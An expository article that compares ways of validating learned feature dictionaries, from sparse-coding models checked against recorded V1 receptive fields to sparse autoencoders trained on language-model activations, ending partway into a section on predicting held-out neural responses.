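# How to tell whether a learned dictionary of features is right: recorded receptive fields, automated interpretability scores and other criteria

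## Image dictionaries, activation dictionaries and what each can be checked against

Dictionary learning methods describe data as sums of a few elements from a large set, called the dictionary, which they learn from the data. To describe a photograph, the method picks a handful of elements, gives each a weight and adds them up. The description is called sparse because almost all the elements have a weight of zero. Engineers use these dictionaries to compress and clean up images and sound. In the 1990s, vision researchers learned dictionaries from photographs of natural scenes and compared the elements with cells in primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive visual input. Since the early 2020s, other researchers have learned dictionaries from the internal activity of language models, hoping that each element will match something the model represents.

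Dictionary learning returns a dictionary from any data, so a good fit doesn't show that the elements are the right ones. Researchers need something else to compare them with. Vision researchers had brain recordings, but nothing similar exists for language models, so people have had to build substitutes.

### Sparse coding of natural images

Physiologists describe a V1 neuron by its receptive field, the pattern of light and dark in the visual field that raises or lowers the neuron's firing. Measurements going back to the 1960s showed fairly consistently that the receptive fields of V1's simple cells are localized (each covers a small region), oriented (each prefers edges or bars at one angle) and bandpass (each prefers detail within a limited range of coarseness). In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) asked whether all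 three properties would follow from requiring a code for natural images to be sparse.

Their model writes a patch of an image, $I(x,y)$, as a weighted sum of basis functions $\phi_i(x,y)$ plus an error. The learning algorithm minimises

$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right),$$

where the $a_i$ are the weights, $\sigma$ sets their scale and $\lambda$ fixes how much sparseness matters relative to accuracy. For natural images the authors used $S(x) = \log(1+x^2)$. This penalty favours concentrating a description on few elements. With $\sigma = 1$, two weights of 1 cost $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$, while a single weight of $\sqrt{2}$, which has the same sum of squares, costs only $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. Learning alternates between two steps. For each patch the algorithm holds the basis functions fixed and finds the weights that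 minimise $E$; then it shifts the basis functions slightly in the direction that lowers $E$ on average over many patches.

Olshausen and Field filtered ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels, to even out the spatial frequencies. They then trained 192 basis functions, initially random, on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, with about 400,000 presentations in all. Most of the functions became localized, oriented and selective for one scale. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of spatial frequency), against roughly 1.5 for simple cells, and they were on average 1.3 times as long as wide, against roughly 2. Olshausen and Field called this "reasonably similar". That seems fair for bandwidth, since their companion paper (1996) gives the physiological range as 1 to 2 octaves, but it is more generous for shape.

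A basis function is the pattern an element adds to the reconstruction, and it need not match a receptive field, which is the pattern that makes a cell respond. The model was therefore also probed with single spots of light at every position, roughly as a physiologist would probe a cell, and the resulting response patterns were very similar in form to the basis functions.

Two further results in the paper make the resemblance more persuasive. Principal component analysis, which looks for perpendicular directions of greatest variance, produced patterns spread across the whole patch, most of them unlike any known cortical receptive field, so a method can fail the comparison with V1. In each test on artificial images built from known elements, the paper's algorithm recovered those elements, which were single pixels, gratings, or Gabor functions (a sinusoidal grating multiplied by a Gaussian envelope,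 the standard description of simple-cell receptive fields). The paper acknowledges that it leaves some properties unexplained, including the selectivity of simple cells for direction and the highly nonlinear responses of neurons at later stages of the visual pathway. Later work made the comparison with recorded cells quantitative.

### Superposition

For each input, a layer of an artificial neural network produces a list of numbers, called activations, one for each neuron. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a research summary from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

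One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe each feature as a direction in the space of activations rather than a neuron. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Using these nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, so when one feature is present, the features whose directions overlap with it appear slightly present too.

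*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest example of superposition, which stores two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each either 0 or 1, in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. The positive part of $h$ recovers $f_1$ and the positive part of $-h$ recovers $f_2$, unless both features are present and cancel. If each is present independently with probability $p$, this readout captures a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which is 75% when $p$ is 0.2 and 99% when $p$ is 0.01. Accurate recovery depends on the nonlinearity as well as sparsity, because a purely linear readout captures at most half the variance, however rare the features are.

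Elhage and colleagues found arrangements like this in small networks trained to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that it does. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating a set of perfectly perpendicular features away from the neuron axes makes every neuron polysemantic without any superposition. There is also evidence that some features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) acknowledges.

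### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition does hold, finding the features becomes a dictionary-learning problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as the mathematical template of classical sparse coding with network activations in place of images. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one wide hidden layer. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, compute the activity of its $i$-th hidden unit on an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as

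$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i ,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\mathbf{b}_d$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$ are learned offsets. This is the encoder. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i ,$$

and training minimises

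$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x}).$$

Each hidden unit is called a latent. The encoder determines when a latent fires, and the latent then adds a multiple of its decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ to the reconstruction. The difference between these two roles is much like that between a receptive field and a basis function. The directions have fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the penalty by making the $f_i$ small and the $\mathbf{d}_i$ long. Many later designs replace the penalty with a hard limit, for example by keeping only the $k$ most active latents on each input and setting the others to zero.

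The loss has the same two parts as the 1996 objective. The larger difference is in how the weights are computed. Olshausen and Field solved a small optimisation problem for every patch, while an SAE computes its latents in one pass. Bricken and colleagues chose the simpler method partly because it scales to huge datasets and partly because they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and extract features that are mathematically present in the activations but that the network itself cannot access.

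Two numbers summarise an SAE's performance on its own terms. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for instance, trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on a layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B with L0 between 80 and 320, so that between about 0.1% and 0.4% of the latents fire on any one token (a word or piece of a word). Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

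$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x}-\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]\rVert_2^2}.$$

It equals 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the mean. Definitions vary a little. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) puts the variance of the errors in the numerator, so a reconstruction that is off by the same amount on every input still scores 1.

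### The first activation dictionaries

Two groups published SAE dictionaries for language models within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. They cited Olshausen and Field's later work for the method. To evaluate the dictionaries, they measured how well explanations written by a language model predicted when latents fired, and edited latents to see how the studied model's output changed.

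Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied an even simpler model, a language model with a single layer containing 512 neurons. They learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents from 8 billion of its activation vectors. One latent fires on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and that share rises from 25% where the latent barely fires to 98% where it fires strongly. No single neuron behaves this way. They trained a second model on the same text from a different random start and found a closely matching latent in it (correlation 0.91). They took such matches as a sign that features exist beyond individual models, but stayed agnostic on whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description after the fact. Their caution was warranted because both models had learned from the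 same text, so the agreement could reflect the text rather than something about networks.

The paper also reports a long, unsuccessful search for a single number that would show whether an autoencoder was working. It relied instead on reading examples, counting how many latents fired and how often, checking reconstruction error, and testing the method on toy models whose features were known.

### What each dictionary can be checked against

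Olshausen and Field fitted their dictionary to photographs, then compared it with cells that other laboratories had recorded in animals. The fitting objective used no neural recordings, so a resemblance between basis functions and receptive fields was evidence about the cortex.

A researcher fits an activation dictionary to a layer's activations and then offers it as an explanation of that same layer. Training aims for good reconstruction, so achieving it is not very surprising.

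Anthropic notes that researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input, which no physiologist can do with a brain. But in V1 the single cell was a natural unit of comparison, because one basis function could be checked against one receptive field. If superposition holds, a single neuron in a language model is the wrong unit, and even a perfect recording of every neuron doesn't yield a list of features obtained independently of the dictionary. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) starts from the problem that nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the field relies on proxy metrics.

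Activation dictionaries have had a partial substitute for the V1 recordings from the start. Training never uses a latent's effect on the network's output, so that effect can serve as a check. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that a dictionary trained on activations could in theory capture structure in the text alone, with no relevance to how the network works. But when they removed the Arabic latent's contribution, the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. This is outside evidence, but it is weaker than the V1 recordings, because pushing along a direction that blends two features would also change the output.

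### Four claims about a dictionary

Someone who calls a dictionary good may be claiming any of four things, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

The most modest claim about a dictionary is that it compresses the data, meaning that a few elements at a time reproduce the data well. L0 and explained variance measure this, but a dictionary can compress data well even when its elements are wrong. In a test by Korznikov and colleagues on synthetic data, autoencoders reached an explained variance of about 0.71, while three of the four designs found only 7 to 9% of the features built into the data.

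A dictionary's elements may also be intelligible, meaning that a person or a language model can state when each is active. But a description can fit an element well even if the network has learned nothing corresponding to that element. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) obtained similar scores in many settings from trained language models and ones with random weights. A network may also use a feature that nobody can describe. Elhage and colleagues imagine a protein-folding network that relies on a chemical structure no scientist yet understands.

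Most people care about whether the elements are true features, meaning variables that the network itself represents or uses. Representing and using are different standards, and Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels across that range. The first requires only that some decoder can extract information about the feature from the activations. The second requires that a specified kind of decoder can read the feature's value to a specified accuracy. The third is recovering the feature's own direction, the fourth is replacing the activations with their reconstruction without changing behaviour, and the fifth is intervening on the feature to change behaviour through the claimed pathway. The sixth requires the account to predict correctly what happens under conditions it was not fitted to. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the others. A receptive field is fairly low on this scale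 because it describes what a cell responds to, but not what the rest of the brain does with the response.

All six levels rely on the term "feature", which has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but that admits arbitrary mixtures. They also considered counting only properties that humans understand, but that excludes the protein example. They preferred to count any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition was slightly circular. In practice, researchers know the true features for certain only when they have planted them or compiled them into a network.

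Finally, someone may claim that a dictionary is complete. Olshausen and Field used the word for their image code, meaning that the basis functions span the space of images, so some combination of them can build any patch. To be complete enough for inspecting a network, a dictionary must contain every feature relevant to the question at hand, and each feature's latent must fire whenever the feature is present. Cunningham and colleagues included the first requirement in their problem statement, which calls for a dictionary with a close match for every unknown feature of the network. Even a good latent can fail the second. The Arabic latent did not fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", the equivalent of "the", where a different latent fired instead, so anyone watching only the Arabic latent would have missed them. Reconstruction error is unlikely to reveal a feature that is absent altogether,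 because a rare feature adds almost nothing to an average over billions of tokens.

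## Comparing learned filters with receptive fields recorded in V1

Olshausen and Field compared their basis functions with V1 by appearance and by two averages. A model with the right averages could still have the wrong spread of shapes, so a stricter comparison needs the same measurements, taken in the same way, from many individual cells and from the model.

### Reverse correlation

The physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel mapped the first cortical receptive fields by hand, flashing lines at different places and noting where a cell responded. Ringach (2004) recounts in *Mapping receptive fields in primary visual cortex* that they discovered orientation selectivity by accident, when a cell fired in response to the moving shadow of a slide's edge. In reverse correlation, which depends less on luck, the experimenter shows the cell a rapid random sequence of stimuli, records its spikes,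 and works out which stimuli tended to come just before them.

The method assumes that a cell applies a set of weights to the image and converts the weighted sum into a firing rate:

$$r = \varphi(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ lists the brightness of each point relative to the average, $\mathbf{w}$ is the receptive field, and $\varphi$ is a fixed function that, for instance, turns negative sums into zero. If the stimuli are suitably random, the average of the stimuli, each weighted by the response it produced,

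$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \frac{\sum_i r_i\,\mathbf{x}_i}{\sum_i r_i},$$

is proportional to $\mathbf{w}$.

For example, a cell might see three pixels with weights $+1$, $-1$ and $0$. Each pixel is bright ($+1$) or dark ($-1$) at random, and the cell fires only when the weighted sum is positive, which requires the first pixel to be bright and the second dark. The third pixel is then equally likely to be bright or dark, so the average stimulus before a spike is $(+1, -1, 0)$, which is the receptive field. If the stimuli were photographs instead of random pixels, the average could give weight to pixels that the cell ignores, because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar brightness.

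To Ringach's knowledge, Erich Sutter made the first complete map of this kind in 1975, from a simple cell in a cat. He used an oscilloscope, two tape recorders and a camera whose shutter stayed open to add up the images. Jones and Palmer later used bright and dark dots to map a population of cat cells and found that Gabor functions approximated the shapes of the receptive fields well.

*Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields* (Ringach, 2002) provides the maps of monkey cells that most later modellers have used. Ringach recorded from anaesthetised macaques while showing them gratings instead of dots. Any small image is a sum of gratings with different orientations, spatial frequencies and phases. The correlation between a cell's firing and the appearance of each grating gives that grating's weight in the receptive field, and the weighted gratings add up to the map.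 A cell's map changes over the milliseconds after a stimulus, so Ringach analysed each map at the delay where it was strongest (74 milliseconds for one example cell, 56 for another).

Eye movements can ruin a receptive-field map, and even a paralysed animal's eyes move slightly. A typical cell in this part of the macaque's visual field prefers about 4 cycles per degree, so one cycle of its pattern covers 15 minutes of arc, and a drift of 2 minutes shifts the pattern by 48 degrees of phase. Ringach kept only recordings in which the eyes appeared stable before and after the mapping. Where he had enough data, he also mapped the cell separately from the first and second halves of the recording and rejected it if the two maps differed significantly in position or phase. These checks left 70 of 107 measurements. He also excluded cells whose phase drifted during the response, most of which were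 selective for the direction of motion. The benchmark therefore favours cells with clean, stable maps and is not a random sample of V1.

### The Gabor fit and the shape measures

To compare shapes, Ringach fitted each map with a Gabor function,

$$h(x',y') = A\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{y'^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f x' + \phi).$$

The coordinates $x'$ and $y'$ run across and along the stripes of the grating, starting from the centre of the receptive field. The widths $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ describe the Gaussian envelope in those two directions, $f$ is the spatial frequency, $\phi$ is the phase and $A$ is the strength. He then reduced the shape to two numbers,

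$$n_x = \sigma_x f, \qquad n_y = \sigma_y f,$$

which give the size of the envelope in cycles of the grating. An envelope 0.1 degrees wide with a grating of 4 cycles per degree has $n_x = 0.1 \times 4 = 0.4$. If the envelope is 0.15 degrees long, $n_y$ is 0.6.

The first number, $n_x$, largely determines how many light and dark bands (subfields) the receptive field has. A field with phase 0 has a peak at its centre. If $n_x = 0.4$, half a cycle from the centre is 1.25 envelope widths away, where the pattern has the opposite sign and 46% of its central strength. A full cycle out, the strength is down to 4%, so the field has one strong central band, two clear flanks and little else. If $n_x = 0.8$, the strengths at half a cycle, one cycle and one and a half cycles are 82%, 46% and 17%, so the field has several more visible bands. If $n_x = 0.1$, the flanks disappear, and if $n_y$ is small too,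 the field is a blob.

In a plot of $n_y$ against $n_x$, blobs therefore lie near the origin and fields with many long bands lie far from it. Ringach's monkey cells fell roughly along a single curve out from the origin, because cells with more bands also tended to have longer ones. Jones and Palmer's cat cells fell in a similar region, shifted slightly towards fewer bands. Ringach suggested that this shift might come from the stimuli. A small dot at the edge of a receptive field may be too weak to make the cell fire, which would make the envelope look smaller than it is. The benchmark may therefore partly reflect the mapping method.

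The two numbers don't depend on position, orientation or phase. They also don't depend on overall size, because doubling the size of a pattern doubles $\sigma_x$ and halves $f$. A model whose receptive fields were all the same size could match the recorded cells perfectly on this plot, even though real cells differ widely in size.

In a separate analysis of phase, Ringach found that receptive fields clustered into two types: symmetric fields, with a light or dark centre, and antisymmetric fields, with light on one side and dark on the other. Earlier studies in cats had found phases spread evenly.

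### Why basis functions are not receptive fields

A small example shows how much a unit's receptive field can differ from its basis function. Suppose images have only two pixels and the dictionary has two basis functions, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. To represent the image $(u,v)$, the second basis function must have weight $v$, because only it affects the second pixel. The first then has weight $u-v$, so the first unit's receptive field is $(1,-1)$. This unit responds to light on the first pixel and dark on the second, even though its basis function doesn't affect the second pixel. The difference arises because the two basis functions overlap. If they were perpendicular and had unit length, each unit's receptive field would equal its basis function.

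Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for elements whose weights are as statistically independent as possible. It usually learns as many elements as the data have dimensions. If the elements are the columns of a matrix $\Phi$, the receptive fields, or filters, are the rows of $\Phi^{-1}$.

Sparse coding, which optimises the weights afresh for each image, has no such matrix. The modeller has to map the units with spots, as Olshausen and Field did, or with noise, and apply reverse correlation to the weights. Ringach also derived a shortcut. At the solution for an image $I$, the pull towards accurate reconstruction balances the pull towards sparseness:

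$$\Phi^{T}(I-\Phi a) = \lambda S'(a).$$

Mapping stimuli are weak, so the weights $a$ stay near zero, where the slope of a smooth penalty is roughly proportional to $a$. Replacing the right-hand side by $\mu a$ and solving gives

$$a = (\Phi^{T}\Phi + \mu \mathbf{1})^{-1}\Phi^{T} I,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the identity matrix. The rows of the matrix in front of $I$ are the approximate receptive fields. With $\mu = 0.1$, they had an overall correlation of 0.89 with maps that Olshausen had obtained by a full simulation. The derivation also exposes a weakness of mapping experiments. Weak random stimuli make a sparse code act almost like a set of fixed filters, so the resulting map says little about how elements compete to explain a strong natural image.

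### Two comparisons with opposite results

In *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells* (1998), van Hateren and van der Schaaf compared the distributions of filter properties with published recordings from macaques. They took 4,212 photographs of woods, open landscapes and towns and ran ICA many times on different subsets, typically with 120,000 patches of 18 by 18 pixels. They compared the cells with the filters rather than the basis functions, and said that Olshausen and Field's figures for basis functions were therefore not fully comparable.

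A chi-squared test found no significant difference between the distributions for ICA filters and simple cells in spatial frequency bandwidth ($p > 0.26$), orientation bandwidth ($p > 0.18$), length ($p > 0.68$) or aspect ratio ($p > 0.47$). The distributions of the spatial frequency at which each filter or cell responds best differed clearly ($p < 0.001$). Simple cells work at many different scales, but nearly all the ICA filters had scales close to the finest that the pixel grid allowed.

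The four matches are weaker than they look from the $p$-values. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf got visibly different filters from waterside and woodland scenes, and they used this variation between sets of photographs as the error bar on the model's distributions. A wide error bar makes a mismatch harder to detect. Their images had no natural scale in visual angle, so they stretched the length axis until the model fitted the cells, and the comparison therefore tested only the shape of the length distribution. To obtain aspect ratios for the cells, they assumed that the whole envelope was three times as wide as the central band.

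They suggested that the mismatch in scale might disappear with moving images. In a preliminary analysis of video, ICA produced many filters tuned to low spatial frequencies, which were associated with fast motion in the scene.

Four years later, Ringach compared some of the same ICA filters, along with receptive fields that Olshausen had obtained from sparse coding, with his 70 maps. Neither model matched the recorded cells. The ICA filters clustered tightly in the $(n_x, n_y)$ plane, to the right of the recorded cells, so they had too many bands and varied too little. The sparse-coding fields were more spread out, but the vast majority also had too many bands. Neither model produced many blob-like fields, which are common in all layers of macaque V1. The sparse-coding fields did tend to be antisymmetric, like those of the monkey cells with sharp tuning.

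Similar filters may have passed in 1998 and failed in 2002 partly because the cells were measured differently. The older bandwidth figures came from cells' spiking responses to gratings. Ringach's 2004 review points out that tuning measured this way depends on the function $\varphi$ as well as the receptive field, because a firing threshold cuts off weak responses and makes a cell look more selective. Extra bands also make a filter more selective, so the ICA filters could have matched the sharpened responses of real cells while having the wrong receptive fields. At least one of the 1998 matches would then be a coincidence, although none of these papers tested this directly.

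The comparison also depends on which cells were recorded. *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?* (Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke, 2013) suggests that earlier experimenters missed blob-like cells because they searched with oriented bars and gratings, which make such cells hard to find. About 30% of the filters from van Hateren and van der Schaaf's first runs were unoriented. They excluded these as artefacts of the pixel grid, and since the filters covered only a few pixels, they may well have been right. But the filters would have looked less like artefacts if the published recordings had already contained many unoriented cells.

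Ringach called it premature to reject the principles of sparse coding in V1. He noted that the predicted receptive-field shapes depend on the training images, how they are preprocessed, the learning algorithm, and whether the input is still or moving, and that nobody had explored these choices thoroughly. Simple cells might also have some purpose other than representing the whole image, or squared error might be the wrong measure of accuracy. He made his data available as a benchmark, so later modellers could compare their results with it while developing their models.

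### Models revised to meet the recordings

Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, traced the failure to the kind of sparseness in the earlier models. Olshausen and Field's "soft" penalty limits average activity but lets many units be slightly active. Rehn and Sommer instead limited the *number* of active units, which they called hard sparseness. An SAE that keeps only the $k$ most active latents differs from one with a penalty in the same way. Rehn and Sommer's network produced a range of shapes, including blobs, that agreed well with the recordings from cat and monkey.

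Whether that counts as a prediction depends on how the sparseness level was set. Bornschein and colleagues object that the two earlier linear models with many blob-like fields both had hand-set sparseness, and that in one case the modellers picked the level that best reproduced the recorded distribution. The second objection appears to refer to Rehn and Sommer's model. If so, hard sparseness made the match possible, but Rehn and Sommer used the recordings to help choose the sparseness level that produced it.

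Preprocessing may also explain part of the match. Lörincz, Palotai and Szirtes (2012), in *Efficient Sparse Coding in Early Sensory Processing*, got a similar distribution mainly by changing the step before sparse coding. They split each image into a smooth part, common to many images, and a residue of local detail, then learned a dictionary of 4,096 elements from 16-by-16-pixel patches of the residue. The split made the elements compact and varied, with many blobs among them, whereas without it many elements spread across the whole patch. They noted that the whitening filter in Rehn and Sommer's model has nearly the same effect on the image's frequencies, so some of that model's success may come from the filter rather than from hard sparseness.

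Lörincz and colleagues also tuned their model, finding the value of a single parameter that best fitted the recorded cells. This parameter controls how much of the image goes into the smooth part, and at higher values most elements stopped looking like edges. The researchers also dropped the smallest filters, which they could not fit reliably with Gabor functions, so their plot understates the number of blobs.

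In 2011 Zylberberg and colleagues addressed a different problem, that nobody knew how cortex could carry out the optimisation in these models. They built a network of spiking neurons in which each connection changes according to signals available at that connection, and it too learned a broad range of shapes. The modellers still had to choose a target firing rate, which largely sets how sparse the code is. An advantage of the network over a purely abstract code is that it also yields predictions about wiring. *Diversity priors for learning early visual features* (Xiong, Rodríguez-Sánchez and colleagues, 2015) reports that inhibition between two neurons in the network was proportional to the similarity of their receptive fields, which a physiologist could look for in cortex without measuring $n_x$.

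Xiong and colleagues trained a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple probabilistic network, with a penalty on similarity between the units' weights, rather than starting from sparseness or independence. They reported that the resulting shapes did not deviate much from Ringach's. However, they mapped their units with patches from the training images instead of random noise, which makes their maps less comparable with Ringach's, even though they had reduced the correlations between pixels beforehand.

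#### A model of occlusion

Bornschein and colleagues replaced the assumption that image elements add up. In a real scene, a branch hides another branch behind it. Their model approximates this by giving each pixel the value of the active element that is strongest there, whether positive or negative. They compared it with a linear model that added the elements but was otherwise identical. In both models, each element was either fully present or absent.

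They also let the learning procedure estimate the sparseness and the noise level from the photographs. Apart from the preprocessing, they then had to choose only the patch size and the number of elements, and they tried many numbers of elements. None of these settings came from the recordings, so their result can more fairly be called a prediction than that of any other revised model. However, they knew which result they hoped for, because people had often complained that the linear models produced too few blobs.

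The occlusion model produced a much larger share of blob-like fields than the linear model in every experiment and control, including those where the two had equal sparseness. Different preprocessing changed the shares, but the occlusion model's remained larger. Its share tended to be higher than those in recordings from macaques, ferrets and mice, while the linear models' shares were much lower than the recorded ones.

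Bornschein and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference. A linear model can make a blob by adding two crossed Gabor patterns and scaling down the sum, so a separate blob element is of little use. If elements can't be scaled, the sum is too strong, and a blob element becomes more useful. If only the strongest element sets each pixel's value, no combination of Gabor patterns makes a blob, so the model has to learn one. This explanation is more informative than a match alone, because it identifies which assumption produces the blobs and why. It may also help explain why some models that add elements, but use more discrete weights, produced many blobs.

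Bornschein and colleagues considered the shapes of the remaining, Gabor-like fields "less instructive" for choosing between the two models. The occlusion model's average was closer to that of the macaque cells, but both models gave broad distributions that overlapped the recordings. Comparisons in the $(n_x, n_y)$ plane had shown the failures of ICA and standard sparse coding, but they could barely separate these two models, even though the models make different assumptions about how images form.

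Choosing by reconstruction accuracy would have selected the wrong model. On four example patches, standard sparse coding had normalised errors between 0.08 and 0.12, while the occlusion model had errors between 0.42 and 0.63. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the occlusion model, since it used only the most likely set of elements for each patch and the model can use more than that. Still, the code with the most accurate reconstructions produced the fewest blobs, and its elements corresponded least well to the visible parts of the image. The occlusion model typically used four or five elements per patch, which usually lined up with actual edges and corners, while its linear counterpart used seven or eight.

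#### A spiking network with realistic wiring

Ruslim, Spencer and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation*, used a more biologically realistic network. It has 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory neurons, which receive spikes from 512 simulated cells of the thalamus, the relay between eye and cortex. Connections strengthen or weaken according to the relative timing of spikes, and each neuron adjusts its threshold to keep its firing near a target rate. The training procedure does not minimise a reconstruction error plus a sparseness penalty. After training the network on patches from 1,000 of van Hateren's photographs, they mapped every neuron's receptive field with 100,000 noise images, much as a physiologist would.

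Ruslim and colleagues fitted Gabor functions to the receptive fields of their model's 400 excitatory neurons, with an error below 10% for 369 of them. The fitted shapes fell in the same region of the $(n_x, n_y)$ plane as those of cat and macaque cells, but they reported the match as partial because recorded cells also occupied parts of the plane where the model had none.

It is harder to say how much of this match was a prediction. The network has nearly forty listed settings, including target rates of 2 spikes per second for excitatory neurons and 4 for inhibitory ones. Ruslim and colleagues justified many of them from experiments or the theory of balanced networks, and they don't describe searching for settings that would fit Ringach's cells. They did test the network with different firing rates, sizes and connection strengths, but they tracked only sparseness and the correlation between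 receptive fields, so these tests don't show how much the match in shape depends on the settings.

### What a match in shapes certifies

When the shapes of a model's filters match the recorded ones, its learning rule, with the images, preprocessing and settings used, can produce roughly the variety of receptive fields found in V1. This is an achievement, since ICA and the original sparse coding both fell short of it. Failures are also informative, because Ringach's comparison ruled out particular versions of two theories that had looked convincing when people judged them by eye.

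We learn much less about which theory is correct from a success than from a failure. Models based on hard sparseness, a different filter before the dictionary, local learning in spiking neurons, a penalty on similar units, and occlusion all came close to the same data. They can't all be the reason V1 has the receptive fields it does, though several could contribute. A modeller who can see the data can also easily match seventy points in a plane by adjusting a setting. If the modeller tried several settings and kept the best one, the match needs a second test on properties or cells not used to choose the setting. Scale is an obvious property to test, because the 1998 comparison failed there and the $(n_x, n_y)$ plane leaves it out.

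The comparison also covers only populations. No unit in any of these models stands for a particular cell in a particular monkey, so the two distributions could match perfectly even if the model could not predict how any one cell would respond to a new image. This is the larger gap if the question is whether the brain uses the learned elements. Bornschein and colleagues proposed an experiment that would partly address it. Researchers would find several simple cells that respond to the same place in the visual field, show them two lines separately and then crossed, and compare the responses. If the elements add up, the response to the crossing should differ more from the responses to the single lines than if only the stronger element counts.

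## Predicting responses that were held out

To test whether a model can predict how individual neurons respond, researchers record a neuron's responses to many images and set some of the images aside. They fit the model to the remaining responses, or use one fixed beforehand, and compare its predictions for the held-out images with the neuron's recorded responses. The score is the share of the neuron's repeatable response that the model predicts.

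### The noise ceiling

A V1 neuron rarely responds exactly the same way twice to the same image. A model given only the image can't predict this variation, so even a perfect model would not explain all the variance. Researchers call the best attainable score the noise ceiling, and they estimate it by showing the same images repeatedly.

Suppose a neuron fires 3 spikes on average for image A and 7 for image B, and each response is equally likely to be 2 spikes above or below its average. The responses are then 1 and 5 for A, and 5 and 9 for B, with a total variance of 8. Noise, the variance among responses to the same image, accounts for 4 of this, and the difference between the images accounts for the other 4. A perfect model predicts 3 and 7. Its mean squared error is 4, so it explains only half the total variance. A model that predicts 4 and 6 has a mean squared error of 5 and explains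 37.5%.

To correct for this, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, subtract the noise variance $\sigma^2$ from both the error and the total:

$$\mathrm{FEV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE} - \sigma^2}{\mathrm{Var}[y] - \sigma^2}.$$

This is the fraction of explainable variance explained. The perfect model now scores 1 and the other scores $1 - (5-4)/(8-4) = 0.75$. The correction is large in practice because the images accounted for only 28.5% of the variance, on average, among the neurons that Cadena and colleagues kept.

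Many studies instead report a correlation, which doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions. Both models in the example have a correlation of 0.71 with the single responses, although one underestimates the difference between the images by half. Only some authors divide the correlation by its estimated ceiling, so scores from different studies are often not comparable.

Most authors also leave out some of the neurons. Cadena and colleagues keep 166 of 262, those for which the images account for at least 15% of the variance in response. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* keeps 14,504 of 29,608 mouse neurons, those that responded reliably to 500 test images shown ten times each. Both rules use only the neurons' recorded responses. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) keeps the neurons that its model predicts with a correlation above 0.4, which are 84% of those recorded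 in V1 but only 52% in V4, a later visual area. This rule makes sense for a study that uses the model in place of the neurons, but the findings then apply only to neurons the model already predicts well.

### Theories and fitted regressions

Since no element of an image dictionary stands for a particular cell, most studies link the two with a regression,

$$r(x) = g\big(\mathbf{w}\cdot\Phi(x) + b\big),$$

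where $\Phi(x)$ lists the values of the features for image $x$, and $g$ is a function such as the exponential. The researchers fit the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$ separately for each neuron.

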